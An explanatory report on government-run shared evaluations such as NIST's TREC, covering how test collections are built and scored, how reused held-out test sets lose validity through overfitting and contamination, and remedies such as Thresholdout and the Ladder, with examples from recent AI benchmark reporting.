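# Government-run shared tests of AI systems, and what happens when held-out test sets are reused

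## What a shared, independently scored test is

Researchers who build search engines or language models test them by running them on a set of questions and scoring the output. In a shared, independently scored test, one outside body sets the questions, keeps the answers and does the scoring, while many groups run their systems on the same material. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, has run one such test, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), every year since 1992. In 2025, 73 groups from 23 countries took part (Soboroff and Awad, *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*, 2026).

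A developer can also write or pick a test, run it, score it and publish the result alone. This need not be dishonest, but the developer chooses the items, the settings and which result to report, and readers usually cannot see what scores other choices would have given.

### What a developer can choose

Settings alone can change a score substantially. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one model scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes the task to the model and stores its work between steps. Under the standard harness, the model carried forward only the notes it had saved. The other harness preserved the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that, with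 the second harness and reasoning effort set to none, the model still scored 96.7%, 34 points above its score at maximum effort in the standard harness.

OpenAI put the 99.9% in its launch announcement. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it had already described how much an earlier model gained from a similar change. Either harness is defensible, since the standard one treats all models alike and the other may be closer to how a customer would run this model. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is not defensible, but the comparison that spread set the new model's 99.9% against its predecessor's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits that its own coverage did this too.

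Then there is the choice of which result to show. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the votes produce a ranking of models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that its organisers let a few companies test many versions in private and withdraw the scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Suppose all 27 had been equally good, with scores that differed only by chance. The best of them would still land, on average, about twice the typical chance error above its true level. (Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, so they are not disinterested, though they disclose it.)

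Outsiders, not Meta, ran the leaderboard, and the selection still happened. An outside scorer is therefore not enough unless the rules also limit how many attempts each group gets and specify what happens to the bad ones. TREC limited attempts early on. According to Harman's *Overview of the Fourth Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-4)*, each group in the 1995 round could submit one or two sets of results for each topic.

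*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairings. That party may be an outside leaderboard, so the figure does not measure how common self-reporting is. Where several parties had reported, their scores differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of pairings. In a narrower set of 181 cases where separate organisations had used the same metric, 94 differed by that much. These rates are far apart and neither allows for chance variation, so they are weak evidence on how often self-reported scores mislead. The evidence on documentation is clearer. For 180 pairings that both a developer and an outsider had scored, the developers disclosed none of the basic settings needed to rerun the test, and the outsiders disclosed about a sixth of them.

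Developers' comparisons with rival models have a similar weakness. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, used language models to code 40 randomly sampled technical reports on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. In 8 of the 40, the developers had rerun the rival models under one common setup. Hiring an outside tester is not enough by itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that public reporting of such work is inconsistent and that developers often mention third-party evaluators only in general terms.

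### From Cranfield to the first TREC

Researchers working on search faced this problem decades earlier. In the late 1950s and the 1960s, Cyril Cleverdon, a librarian at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, tried to find out which way of indexing documents worked best. His early comparison of four indexing systems found little difference between them. Each found between 74% and 82% of the documents it should have, according to *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010), a study by the research institute RTI International.

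Cleverdon's method lasted longer than his result. He put together 1,400 aerospace engineering abstracts, about 200 questions, and a record of which abstracts answered which question. Anyone with a new search technique could then test it on the same material. In *Shared Data and Community Evaluations*, Soboroff calls the data set a sensation for that reason.

Other groups built their own collections over the next 25 years, each with its own quirks and bugs, and Soboroff puts the largest at about 10,000 documents. Obtaining and labelling more texts cost too much, and every group reinvented the process. In 1975 Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed a single large "ideal" collection for British researchers and others to share, but they never got the money to build it.

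Small collections also hindered commercial adoption. According to Rowe and colleagues, Gerard Salton, who had spent decades on automatic indexing at Harvard and Cornell, lobbied the online search company Dialog in the late 1980s to adopt his methods. Dialog hesitated because nobody had shown that they worked on large amounts of text. A few researchers had larger private collections, including Bruce Croft at the University of Massachusetts, who had legal texts from Westlaw, but outsiders could not get the data to verify the results.

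Donna Harman, the NIST researcher who started TREC, said that 30 years of experiments had lacked a concerted effort by groups to use the same data and measures, and a test collection of realistic size. Liberman quotes her in *TREC: 1992-2025 and onwards*.

The chance to fix both came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder. In 1991, according to Voorhees in *TREC: Continuing Information Retrieval's Tradition of Experimentation*, DARPA asked NIST to build a large collection for its text-processing programme, Tipster. The collection was to hold about a million documents, some 100 times as many as any other public collection, according to NIST's *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) 25th Anniversary Symposium*. NIST proposed adding a workshop open to groups that DARPA did not fund, and DARPA agreed.

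The documents were hard to assemble. Liberman, who helped, remembers truckloads of magnetic tape, nearly impenetrable formats, and negotiations over distribution rights. One account gives the final size as about 750,000 documents and another as 1,077,909. The lower figure covers only the first two discs, which hold about 742,000 records according to Harman's table, while the higher figure includes a third disc with some 336,000 more.

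The first TREC met in Maryland in November 1992 with about 25 groups, two gigabytes of text and 50 questions. NIST's *A Brief History of TREC* describes it as mainly an exercise in scaling up. Most groups had to rebuild large parts of their systems to process the data.

### What a neutral scorer adds

NIST gains credibility by not competing. It sells no search engine, so it has no product that would benefit from its choice of questions or how strictly it marks the answers. This matters when the contestants are commercial rivals, as Lexis-Nexis, Oracle, Siemens and Xerox were in the 1995 round. It is hard to imagine any of them accepting a test that one of the others had written. NIST did have its own retrieval software, but Harman's list of participants for that year does not include NIST. It does include the Department of Defense, whose agency DARPA was paying part of the bill, so the scorer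 was separate from the contestants but the sponsor was not.

Participants get data that none of them could afford, or would have paid for, alone. Rowe and colleagues explain this as a market failure. A firm that builds a large test collection bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to others who use the collection or learn from the results, so each firm waits for someone else to build one. A public body can pay once for all of them. Rowe and colleagues put the cost to NIST and its partners at $29 million between 1991 and 2009, in 2009 dollars, or about $1.5 million a year.

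The study's estimate of the benefits, $3.35 to $5.07 for every dollar spent, deserves less trust than its cost figure. NIST commissioned the study, and the estimate rests on a survey that asked researchers what TREC's resources were worth to them, with 93 respondents in the United States. Still, the costs are low enough that much smaller benefits would justify them.

Participants also help build and correct the test. NIST's assessors cannot read a million documents for every question, so they read those that the participants' systems ranked highest, a method called pooling. Many groups working on one data set also find its errors faster than its makers would.

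### The parts of a test

A test collection is a fixed set of documents, a set of topics, and judgments of which documents answer which topic. A topic is a written statement of what a searcher wants to find. Topic 168, from the 1994 round, was a request for documents on the federal government's role in financing Amtrak, the US passenger railway, including articles that compared Amtrak's subsidies with those for air and bus travel.

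A relevance judgment is an assessor's decision on whether, or how well, a document answers a topic. For topic 168, an assessor would accept an article about a vote on Amtrak's subsidy and reject one about a change to its timetable. A run is one system's output on all topics, which its makers submit for scoring. In 1995, a run on the main task had 50 ranked lists, one per topic, of up to 1,000 documents each.

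A shared test measures something only if the system has not seen it beforehand. A held-out test set consists of items that developers keep out of the training and tuning of the systems they measure. At the Message Understanding Conferences, which a US Navy research centre began in 1988, each group built its system with sample messages, then received new messages shortly before the meeting and had to process them without changing the system. One of TREC's two original tasks held out only the topics, and the other held out only the documents. A sequestered test is stricter because the evaluator never releases the items, so developers must bring the system to the data.

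### How a test wears out

NIST publishes most of its collections after each round. Reusing them causes problems, but Voorhees counts their reusability among their important features because a researcher can compare a dozen ideas in the time it would take to build one new test.

Adaptive reuse means changing a system based on its earlier scores on a test set, then scoring it on the same set again. For example, a team building a search system might give more weight to words in headlines, keep the change because its score on the test's 50 search topics goes up, and then try a hundred more ideas the same way. Some of the changes it keeps will help any searcher, but others just happen to suit those 50 topics.

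Test-set overfitting means gains on a test that do not carry over to fresh items of the same kind. Say the team's score rises from 60% to 70% on the old topics. On 50 fresh topics, the original version still gets 60% and the tuned version gets 63%. Leaving chance aside, three points of the gain are real and seven are overfitting. Without the original version's score on the fresh topics, the drop from 70% to 63% might only mean that the new topics are harder.

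Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. If the Amtrak topic and its list of relevant documents are on a public website, a developer that gathers web pages for training may collect them without noticing. Contamination differs from adaptive reuse in that it can happen even if the developer has never looked at a test score.

A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra reached the ceiling of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with a score of 98%. Even a much better model could score only two percentage points higher. Saturation can depend on the settings used. ARC-AGI-3 has almost no room for improvement under settings that produce a score of 99.9%, but plenty under settings that produce 62.7%.

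Relevance judgments can also go out of date. TREC assumes a document is not relevant if no assessor has read it. A new kind of search system may find good documents that no earlier system ranked highly, and it gets no credit for them. Its score is then too low, which is the opposite of the error that overfitting and contamination cause.

Test-set decay covers overfitting, contamination, saturation and outdated judgments, which need different remedies. Locking the items away protects against contamination but does little about overfitting if developers still receive a score after every attempt, because they can use each score to decide which changes to keep. Fresh items of the same difficulty deal with both overfitting and contamination. Saturation requires harder items, since a system whose 99% score on the old items reflects real ability will score about 99% on new ones of the same difficulty.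 A collection with outdated judgments may not need new questions, only assessors to go back and read what the newer systems have found.

How often a shared test needs replacing depends on how fast it loses its value with reuse. If the loss is quick, every test needs replacing after one use, and someone has to pay for new topics and new judgments each time. Replacement also makes scores hard to compare across years. Voorhees warns against using TREC's scores to measure progress from one year to the next, because the differences probably come from the change of test collection. If the loss is slow, an evaluator can keep some items fixed for several years, as a progress set, and compare old systems with new ones directly.

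The other question is whether an institution like TREC suits frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Governments already test some of these models, but mostly under quite different arrangements. NIST (2011) describes TREC's research as precompetitive, with results that everyone shares, and few people would describe the contest between today's leading AI companies that way. TREC's history also gives reason for caution. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, praised TREC to Rowe and colleagues but said it had mattered less to web search since the early 2000s, when its collections stopped keeping up with the amount of text search companies were handling.

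## How TREC builds and scores a test collection

A round of TREC takes most of a year and begins with the choice of tracks, each covering one kind of search problem. Volunteers from universities and companies propose and run most of them. In its call for the 2027 round, TREC (2026) asks proposers to explain in at most four pages which documents they would use, how they would get them judged and who would take part. A programme committee then chooses the tracks. Existing tracks must apply again every year, and a new one generally gets in only if an old one ends. Proposers also need a plan for writing topics and judging documents without NIST's resources, because NIST cannot predict that far ahead how much of this work it can support.

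The 2025 round had ten tracks. Soboroff and Awad describe tracks on finding video clips, products in an online shop, and films or books whose titles the searcher has forgotten. The most popular track, entered by 23 of the 73 groups, was on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection and then writes an answer that cites what it found. Only four groups entered product search. The groups submitted about 600 runs in total, 55 of them for a rehearsal.

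### Documents and topics

Organisers look for documents that resemble what a system would search in real use. The first collections were mostly newspaper and newswire articles. In 2025 the RAG track used passages from web pages. According to TREC's list of that year's tracks, video search used 1.3 million video shots and the biomedical track used more than 30 million abstracts. Groups usually receive the documents and some practice topics in spring, then have a few months to build their systems.

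NIST's assessors write the topics for many tracks and later judge the documents. They are contractors, and most are retired intelligence analysts. In the format NIST settled on in 1996, a topic has a short title, a description, and a narrative that explains what makes a document relevant. Few current tracks follow this format exactly. The RAG track went from short, keyword-style queries in 2024 to requests of several sentences in 2025 because its organisers wanted to imitate longer research tasks, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026).

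Assessors search the collection briefly before settling on a topic, because a topic with hundreds of easy answers, or none, does little to separate good systems from bad ones. For the Million LLM track, in which systems choose the language model best suited to a question, an assessor wrote a question, sent it to three current models, and reworded it until none gave a satisfactory answer. This produces hard questions, but it also favours questions that those three models happened to be bad at.

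### One attempt, before the answers exist

The organisers release the test topics late in the process. According to TREC's guide for newcomers, groups typically have two to three weeks to run their systems on the topics and submit the results. Groups had longer in the 2025 track on half-remembered films and books, which released its test topics on 12 July and accepted results until 10 September, after TREC extended the deadline.

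Groups run their systems on their own machines and send in only the output. In the retrieval part of the 2025 RAG track, TREC asked for a ranked list of the 100 best passages for each topic. Because NIST does not need to install anyone's software, the test is cheap to run and companies can take part without handing over their code.

This means participants can read every question weeks before the deadline. The test is still blind because, in most tracks, assessors judge the documents only after the runs have come in, so there is no answer key to leak or to end up in a model's training data. A group can try a hundred versions of its system during those weeks, but it gets no official scores from NIST to help it choose between them. For 2026, TREC's *Call for Participation* puts most deadlines between June and August and the return of scores at about 30 September.

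Each group therefore gets one attempt per round, though it can include several runs. TREC's *Million LLMs Track Illustration* gives a limit of five official runs per team. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) gives a limit of three official runs and five baseline runs for each task. Groups use the extra runs to compare variants of a method.

A group that submits five runs can benefit from luck, though less than Meta could with its 27 versions on Chatbot Arena. On average, the highest-scoring of five equally good runs will exceed its true level by about 1.2 times the typical chance error. A group's runs also tend to resemble each other, which reduces this effect. The group cannot withdraw the other four runs, and NIST publishes every run it receives under the submitting organisation's name.

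One weakness of the arrangement is that nothing physically stops a group from reading the topics, judging its own results, and adjusting its system. TREC allows human help but asks groups to declare it. A run counts as automatic if no person intervened between the topic and the query, and as manual otherwise. Some tracks have had stricter rules. In the 2006 question-answering track, TREC required groups to freeze their systems before downloading the questions and to change nothing until they had submitted. In the 2000 round, TREC imposed a similar freeze and gave groups one week to answer.

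NIST cannot inspect a computer in another country, so these rules depend on participants' honesty. They are probably good enough for a research exercise with no prize, but would be less convincing if a large contract depended on the result.

Some tracks also have answers that exist before the test begins, so those answers could leak. An assessor who writes a topic about a half-remembered film already knows which film it is, so NIST has to keep the answer secret. The 2025 video-search track reused its 20 queries from 2024, so any group returning from that year had already seen them.

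### Judging only what the systems found

Cleverdon's collection was small enough for people to judge every document against every question, but TREC's collections are too large for that. One widely used collection, from the 2004 round, has 528,155 documents and 249 topics, so judging every pair would take more than 131 million decisions. Assessors made about 311,000, or about 1,250 per topic, which covers roughly 0.24% of the documents. They found an average of about 70 relevant documents per topic.

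NIST uses pooling to choose which documents the assessors read. Each group ranks its runs in the order it would like NIST to judge them. NIST takes the same number of runs from each group, following that order, so that a group with many runs cannot fill the pool with its own results. For each topic, NIST takes the top documents from each chosen run, perhaps the first 100, then merges the lists and removes duplicates. An assessor reads the remaining documents without knowing which system found which document.

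Where possible, the person who wrote the topic also judges the documents for it. In early rounds, judges marked each document as relevant or not relevant, but most tracks now use grades. The 2025 track on multilingual reports had four grades, from "not relevant" to "very valuable". A "very valuable" document was one that the writer of a report would cite early in the report, perhaps on the first page.

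NIST can treat the unread documents as not relevant because the pool should contain nearly all the relevant ones if enough different systems contribute their best results. NIST uses the same judgments to score runs that did not contribute to the pool.

### From judgments to a score

NIST's scoring program reports about 85 numbers for each run, most of which are based on precision and recall. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant. Recall is the share of all known relevant documents that the system retrieved. Suppose assessors know of four relevant documents for a topic, and a run has three of them in its top five. At rank five, the run's precision is 3/5, or 0.6, and its recall is 3/4, or 0.75.

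Neither number depends on the order of the documents within those five. A searcher would rather have the good documents at the top, and average precision takes account of this. To calculate it, go down the list and note the precision at each rank where a relevant document appears. Add these values up, then divide by the total number of known relevant documents, including those the run missed. As a formula,

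AP = (sum of the precision at each rank that holds a relevant document) / R,

where R is the number of known relevant documents. A perfect list scores 1, and a relevant document that the run never found adds nothing to the sum.

In this example, the three relevant documents are at ranks 1, 3 and 5, and nobody has judged the document at rank 2. The middle column below shows the official calculation. The last column shows the calculation if the document at rank 2 were relevant, which would bring the total number of relevant documents to five.

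| Rank | Official judgment | Precision in the official score | Precision if rank 2 was relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relevant | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | None, so counts as not relevant | – | 1 |
| 3 | Relevant | 2/3 | 1 |
| 4 | Not relevant | – | – |
| 5 | Relevant | 3/5 | 4/5 |
| Average precision | | (1 + 2/3 + 3/5)/4 = 0.57 | (1 + 1 + 1 + 4/5)/5 = 0.76 |

The missing judgment lowers this run's score by 0.19. A missing judgment can also inflate a run's score. Suppose a second run has the same three relevant documents at ranks 1, 3 and 5 but doesn't retrieve the unjudged document. Its official score is also 0.57, but its correct score is (1 + 2/3 + 3/5)/5, or 0.45, because there are five relevant documents and the official calculation counts only four. The two runs' correct scores therefore differ by 0.31 on this topic, although their official scores are equal.

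NIST averages each run's scores over all topics, giving every topic the same weight regardless of how many relevant documents it has. When the scores are average precision, this average is called mean average precision.

### How much the pools miss

Whether missing judgments do this kind of damage in practice depends on how many there are and which systems retrieved the affected documents. Harman and Justin Zobel, a computer scientist, independently checked early TREC collections. According to Soboroff and Awad, both found relevant documents missing from the pools. Most of these documents belonged to topics that already had many known relevant documents. They were also spread evenly across runs, which matters more for comparisons because an error that affects all systems about equally doesn't change their order.

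Zobel then tested how each run would have scored if its makers had not taken part. Assessors judge all the top documents from a run that contributes to the pool, but not all of those from an outside run. So he took each run in turn, removed from the list of relevant documents those that only this run had found, and recalculated its score. In this leave-out-uniques test, a sharp fall in the score means the collection is unfair to systems that did not contribute to the pool.

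In the 1996 collection (TREC-5), runs scored on average 0.5% higher with their unique documents than without them, and no run gained more than 3.5%. The average gain in the 1994 collection (TREC-3) was 2.2%. Zobel used a variant of average precision, but the scale is similar. For a run with a score of 0.300, a gain of 3.5% is about 0.01, far less than the errors in the worked example above.

These numbers are reassuring for newspaper-sized collections and the systems of the 1990s. But the test is somewhat lenient. When Zobel removed one run's unique documents, the same group's other runs stayed in the pool, and they had probably found many of the same documents. A system from a group that contributed no runs might lose more. The test also can't show how a kind of system that nobody had built yet would fare. NIST found in 2005 that pools that are shallow for the size of a collection can favour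 one type of document over another.

### Assessors who disagree

Even after an assessor has read and labeled a document, someone else may disagree with the label. For a topic on black bear attacks, one assessor might accept an article about a grizzly attack and another might reject it, and the topic statement may not settle who is right. Published figures for the overlap between two assessors range from about 30% to more than 70%. The same person may also judge a document differently on another day.

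Disagreement between assessors does less harm to the test than one would expect. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) scored the same systems with different assessors' judgments and found that the rankings were very similar even though the judgments differed substantially. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) lists studies from 1968 and 1992 that had also found average results to be stable.

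A plausible reason is that one assessor judges all the systems on a given topic, so a strict or generous assessor shifts every system's score in the same direction. Much of the remaining effect of assessors' differences cancels out over 50 topics, as long as their tastes do not consistently favour one kind of system.

Researchers usually measure the similarity of two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Studies of assessor disagreement typically report values above 0.9. A tau of 0.9 means that 95% of pairs of systems are in the same order in both rankings. With 40 runs there are 780 pairs, so about 39 would be in a different order, most likely those with nearly equal scores. Voorhees's result therefore supports claims that one system is clearly better than another, but not strong conclusions from a system's exact score or from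 the difference between third and fourth place.

Newer tasks can make the problem worse. The 2025 multilingual track had documents in Russian, Chinese and Arabic, and NIST had no assessor fluent in English and all three of those languages. Three people therefore judged each topic, one per language, and Soboroff and Awad accept that this adds some noise.

### How many topics a comparison needs

The choice of topics matters more than the choice of assessor. *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (2019) identifies topics as the main source of random noise in retrieval experiments. Some topics are far harder than others, and in the 1999 round the best score any system achieved was almost perfect on some and barely 0.1 on others. Systems also have different strengths, so a method that helps on one topic may hurt on another. With only a few topics, a system may win just because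 those topics suited it.

In *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability*, Buckley and Voorhees tested researchers' rules of thumb for experiments. They confirmed that a good experiment needs at least 25 queries and that 50 is better. They also found that precision at rank 30 led to the wrong conclusion about twice as often as average precision did. For precision at rank 10, which web researchers liked because it matches the first page of results, they recommended many more than 50 queries or a very large difference between the systems.

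Voorhees and Buckley returned to the question in 2002 in *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, which treats a comparison between two systems as an error if it would come out the other way on a different set of topics. The likelihood of error depends on the number of topics and the size of the gap between the systems' scores. With 50 topics, the gap in mean average precision has to be about 0.05 to 0.06 before a researcher can be fairly confident that the better system would also score higher on another set.

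A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose the difference between two systems varies from topic to topic with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of the average difference is 0.2 divided by the square root of the number of topics, and the 95% margin of error is about twice that.

| Topics | Approximate 95% margin on the average difference |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.06 |
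| 150 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 0.03 |

An evaluator needs four times as many topics to halve the margin, which is why researchers have recommended such different numbers. *A few good topics* reports that in 1976 Spärck Jones and van Rijsbergen considered fewer than 75 requests to be of little use and 250 usually acceptable. Zobel found that results on one set of 25 topics predicted those on another 25 reasonably well, while Webber and colleagues called for 150 in 2008. Twenty-five topics may be enough to show that one system is far better than another, but they are of little use for detecting the small improvements that most research papers claim.

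The 2025 video track had 20 queries, fewer than the lowest of these recommendations, so only large differences between its runs deserve much confidence.

Evaluators have a good reason to limit the number of topics, because each one takes assessors' time. With 60,000 judgments, NIST could have 50 topics with 1,200 judged documents each or 200 topics with 300 each. With 200 topics, NIST could compare the participating systems more precisely, but the shallower pools would miss more relevant documents, so the collection would be less fair to anyone who used it later.

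### Meeting, publicity and release

Participants get their scores in the autumn and write a "notebook paper" on what they did, which is not peer-reviewed. They then meet to compare methods and failures. TREC planned the 2025 meeting for 17–21 November but held it online on 11 and 12 December. Soboroff and Awad call that year's calendar uncertain and challenging.

TREC ranks the runs but maintains that there are no winners. Each group must sign an agreement on how it will publicise its results, which it now does when submitting its runs, according to TREC's *Information for Active Participants*. Under the agreement, groups may not use their results in advertisements or in press releases to national or international media. They may not compare themselves with other named teams on individual tests, and any comparison between systems must include the results of a statistical significance test.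 Scientific papers must state the limits of the test conditions. Anyone who publishes work mentioning the results must send a copy to TREC's programme chair.

The agreement makes a partial exception for marketing material, including company websites. A company can make claims there if they are accurate, name the measure and refer to the full proceedings. TREC's guide for newcomers describes the ban more broadly, as covering any use of TREC performance in advertising, recruiting or publicity.

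TREC sets these limits because the scores do not measure products. Its statement on advertising explains that a company may enter a research prototype instead of the system it sells, or deliberately make one part of its system worse to study another. A low score may therefore be no guide to what customers would get. The limits also protect participants, since a company is more likely to risk an untried idea if its rivals cannot advertise the bad result. Restricting the use of scores in advertising also makes cheating less attractive, which helps because TREC relies on groups to follow its rules at their own sites.

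TREC has little power to enforce these terms. It can exclude offenders from future rounds, but it does not accept responsibility for claims they make in breach of the agreement. Exclusion hurts a university group that wants to return each year much more than a company that needs good publicity only once.

Groups revise their notebook papers for the public proceedings early in the following year. After an embargo that gives participants time to submit their own work to conferences, NIST releases the documents, topics, judgments and runs to other researchers under a short data agreement. Anyone with the collection can then score a new system on the same topics as often as they like.

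## How reuse makes a held-out score misleading

A team that reuses a test will keep some changes that raised its score only by luck on those test items. How far luck can inflate the score depends on how many attempts the team makes and whether it uses earlier scores to choose the next one.

### Choosing among systems fixed in advance

A system's true score is the average it would get on an endless supply of similar items. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives the standard limit on how far test scores can be from true scores when a developer builds all the candidate systems before seeing any test score, then scores each of them once on the same items.

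The limit combines two results. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one system's score on n independent items is off by more than e is at most 2 exp(−2e²n). By the union bound, the chance that at least one of k systems is off by that much is at most k times as large. Set the product equal to d, the risk of error that the evaluator will accept, and solve for e. With probability at least 1 − d, all k scores then lie within

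sqrt( ln(2k/d) / (2n) )

of their true values, for scores between 0 and 1. With 1,000 items and a 5% risk, the margins are as follows.

| Systems tested | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 6.4 |
| 10,000 | 8.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.4 |

Multiplying the number of systems, k, by 100 adds only about two points at first, and less later, because k is inside a logarithm. The number of items matters much more because it is outside the logarithm.

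The formula has to cover every possible case, so it gives too wide a margin for a small test. With 50 search topics, the margin for a single system is 19 points. A calculation based on the bell curve is more informative. Suppose a team makes 20 variants of its search system, all exactly as good as the original, and the difference between each variant's score and the original's has a standard deviation of 0.10 across topics. This is lower than the 0.2 in the earlier example because variants of one system usually resemble each other more than rival systems do. Over 50 topics, the standard error of the average difference is 0.10/√50, or 0.014.

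If the variants' errors are independent, the luckiest of the 20 will on average appear better than the original by 1.87 standard errors, or about 0.026. If the original scores 0.300, the team will seem to have found a 9% improvement where there is none. With 200 topics, the false improvement would be half as large.

A significance test on each variant does not solve this. At the usual 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the 20 looks significantly better than the original. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) warns of this problem, which it calls false discovery. But readers can allow for it if they know that there were 20 variants and that the team fixed them all in advance.

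### Accuracy on these items and accuracy beyond them

In all these examples, the luck comes from the choice of items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) separates two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do across the wider population of similar questions.

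A model that always gives the same answers and gets 800 of 1,000 questions right has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 80%, however often the evaluator repeats the test. Its generalized accuracy is uncertain by about 2.5 points either way, because a different 1,000 questions might have been easier or harder. Most language models' answers vary from one run to the next. Repeated runs average out that variation, but they can't remove the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

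*New Report*, NIST's announcement of the report, uses results from 22 language models on three benchmarks to illustrate the difference between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Evaluators commonly divide the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. The result is a valid measure of uncertainty about generalized accuracy, but it overstates the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the questions in a benchmark without differing significantly on the population of questions that the benchmark represents.

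Keller and her co-authors recommend a regression method, the generalized linear mixed model, that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each model. It gives narrower margins of error but requires more assumptions. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of science questions, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned. This is a problem for anyone who wants to replace old test questions with equally hard new ones.

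Overfitting to a test set raises a system's accuracy on that test without raising its accuracy on similar new questions. The usual margins of error don't account for this, because they are based on the assumption that the test questions did not influence the system.

### Why feedback makes it worse

The margins in the first table also depend on that assumption. They no longer hold once a developer uses one score to decide what to try next, and Blum and Hardt devised an attack that breaks them badly. Suppose a test has n yes-or-no questions, with secret answers. An attacker who knows nothing about the subject can do the following:

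1. Fill in k answer sheets at random and submit them all.
2. Look at the scores and throw away every sheet that got less than half right.
3. Submit a final sheet that gives, for each question, the answer most common among the remaining sheets.

Each remaining sheet did slightly better than chance, purely by luck. With 1,000 questions, a typical one has about 51.3% right. That advantage is tiny, but the vote adds up hundreds of tiny advantages on the same questions. Blum and Hardt prove that the final sheet's false gain grows in proportion to the square root of k/n, where the gain from picking the best single sheet grows only with the square root of ln(k)/n. For 1,000 questions, the bell-curve approximation gives these scores:

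| Random sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Final sheet, by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 52% |
| 100 | 54% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% |

All of these entries would score 50% on fresh questions. The formula above allows an error of 7.3 points for 1,000 systems fixed in advance. The majority vote's score is off by 21 points, even though the attacker adapted only once, at the end.

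This worst case assumes that the attacker can submit as often as it likes and sees precise scores (for 1,000 questions, accurate to within about three points), and that every question has only two possible answers. Most importantly, it assumes that the attacker isn't trying to build a good system. A real developer tries ideas that have some reason to work, so the square root of k/n describes how much damage is possible rather than how much to expect.

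Overfitting can also happen without bad intentions. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst following a seemingly careful routine. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples. Each had 10,000 random attributes and a label that was in effect a coin toss, so no classifier could be expected to score above 50% on new data. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, then kept only those that correlated in the same direction in the held-out data. A simple classifier built from the 500 strongest scored over 63% on the held-out set. The overfitting happened because the analyst had used the held-out data to choose the attributes, a step meant to prevent it.

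### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose a remedy in which the developer never sees the held-out scores directly. Their procedure, Thresholdout, works like this:

1. The developer submits a system, and the evaluator computes its average score on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two averages are close, say within four points, the evaluator returns the training score. The developer learns only that the held-out score was similar.
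3. If they are further apart, the evaluator returns the held-out score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the evaluator stops answering.

The evaluator also adds noise to the four-point threshold so that a developer can't work out the held-out score by approaching it in small steps. The idea comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any one person in it. If no single held-out item has much effect on the evaluator's replies, a developer can't use those replies to fit a system to the particular items.

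In return, the evaluator can answer a number of requests that grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the budget for detected overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size. A developer who rarely overfits could keep making requests almost indefinitely.

The guarantee is much weaker at realistic test sizes. For 100 submissions, a budget of ten, an error of at most five points and a 5% risk, the theorem's formula requires about 55 million held-out items. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the formula's constants for direct use, and they chose looser settings in their simulation. With those settings and 10,000 held-out items, the procedure prevented the false 63%. In a second simulation, where 20 of the attributes carried some information, the analyst still found a good classifier. The evidence that the method works on a test of ordinary size therefore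 comes from experiments on artificial data.

The noise also hides small differences between systems, which are often the ones developers care about. The evaluator needs a training score for comparison, but a company may not want to hand over its training data. The company could instead supply its own estimate of the score, since the proof allows an estimate from any source.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is simpler because it aims to give an accurate score only for the best submission so far, not for every submission. That is enough for the competitions they designed it for, in which a public leaderboard shows each team's best score. The evaluator chooses a step, such as one percentage point. If a new submission beats the published score by more than the step, the evaluator publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise the published score stays the same.

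| Submission | Actual score on the test | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70.2 | 70 |
| Second | 70.9 | 70 |
| Third | 69.5 | 70 |
| Fourth | 71.3 | 71 |
| Fifth | 71.9 | 71 |

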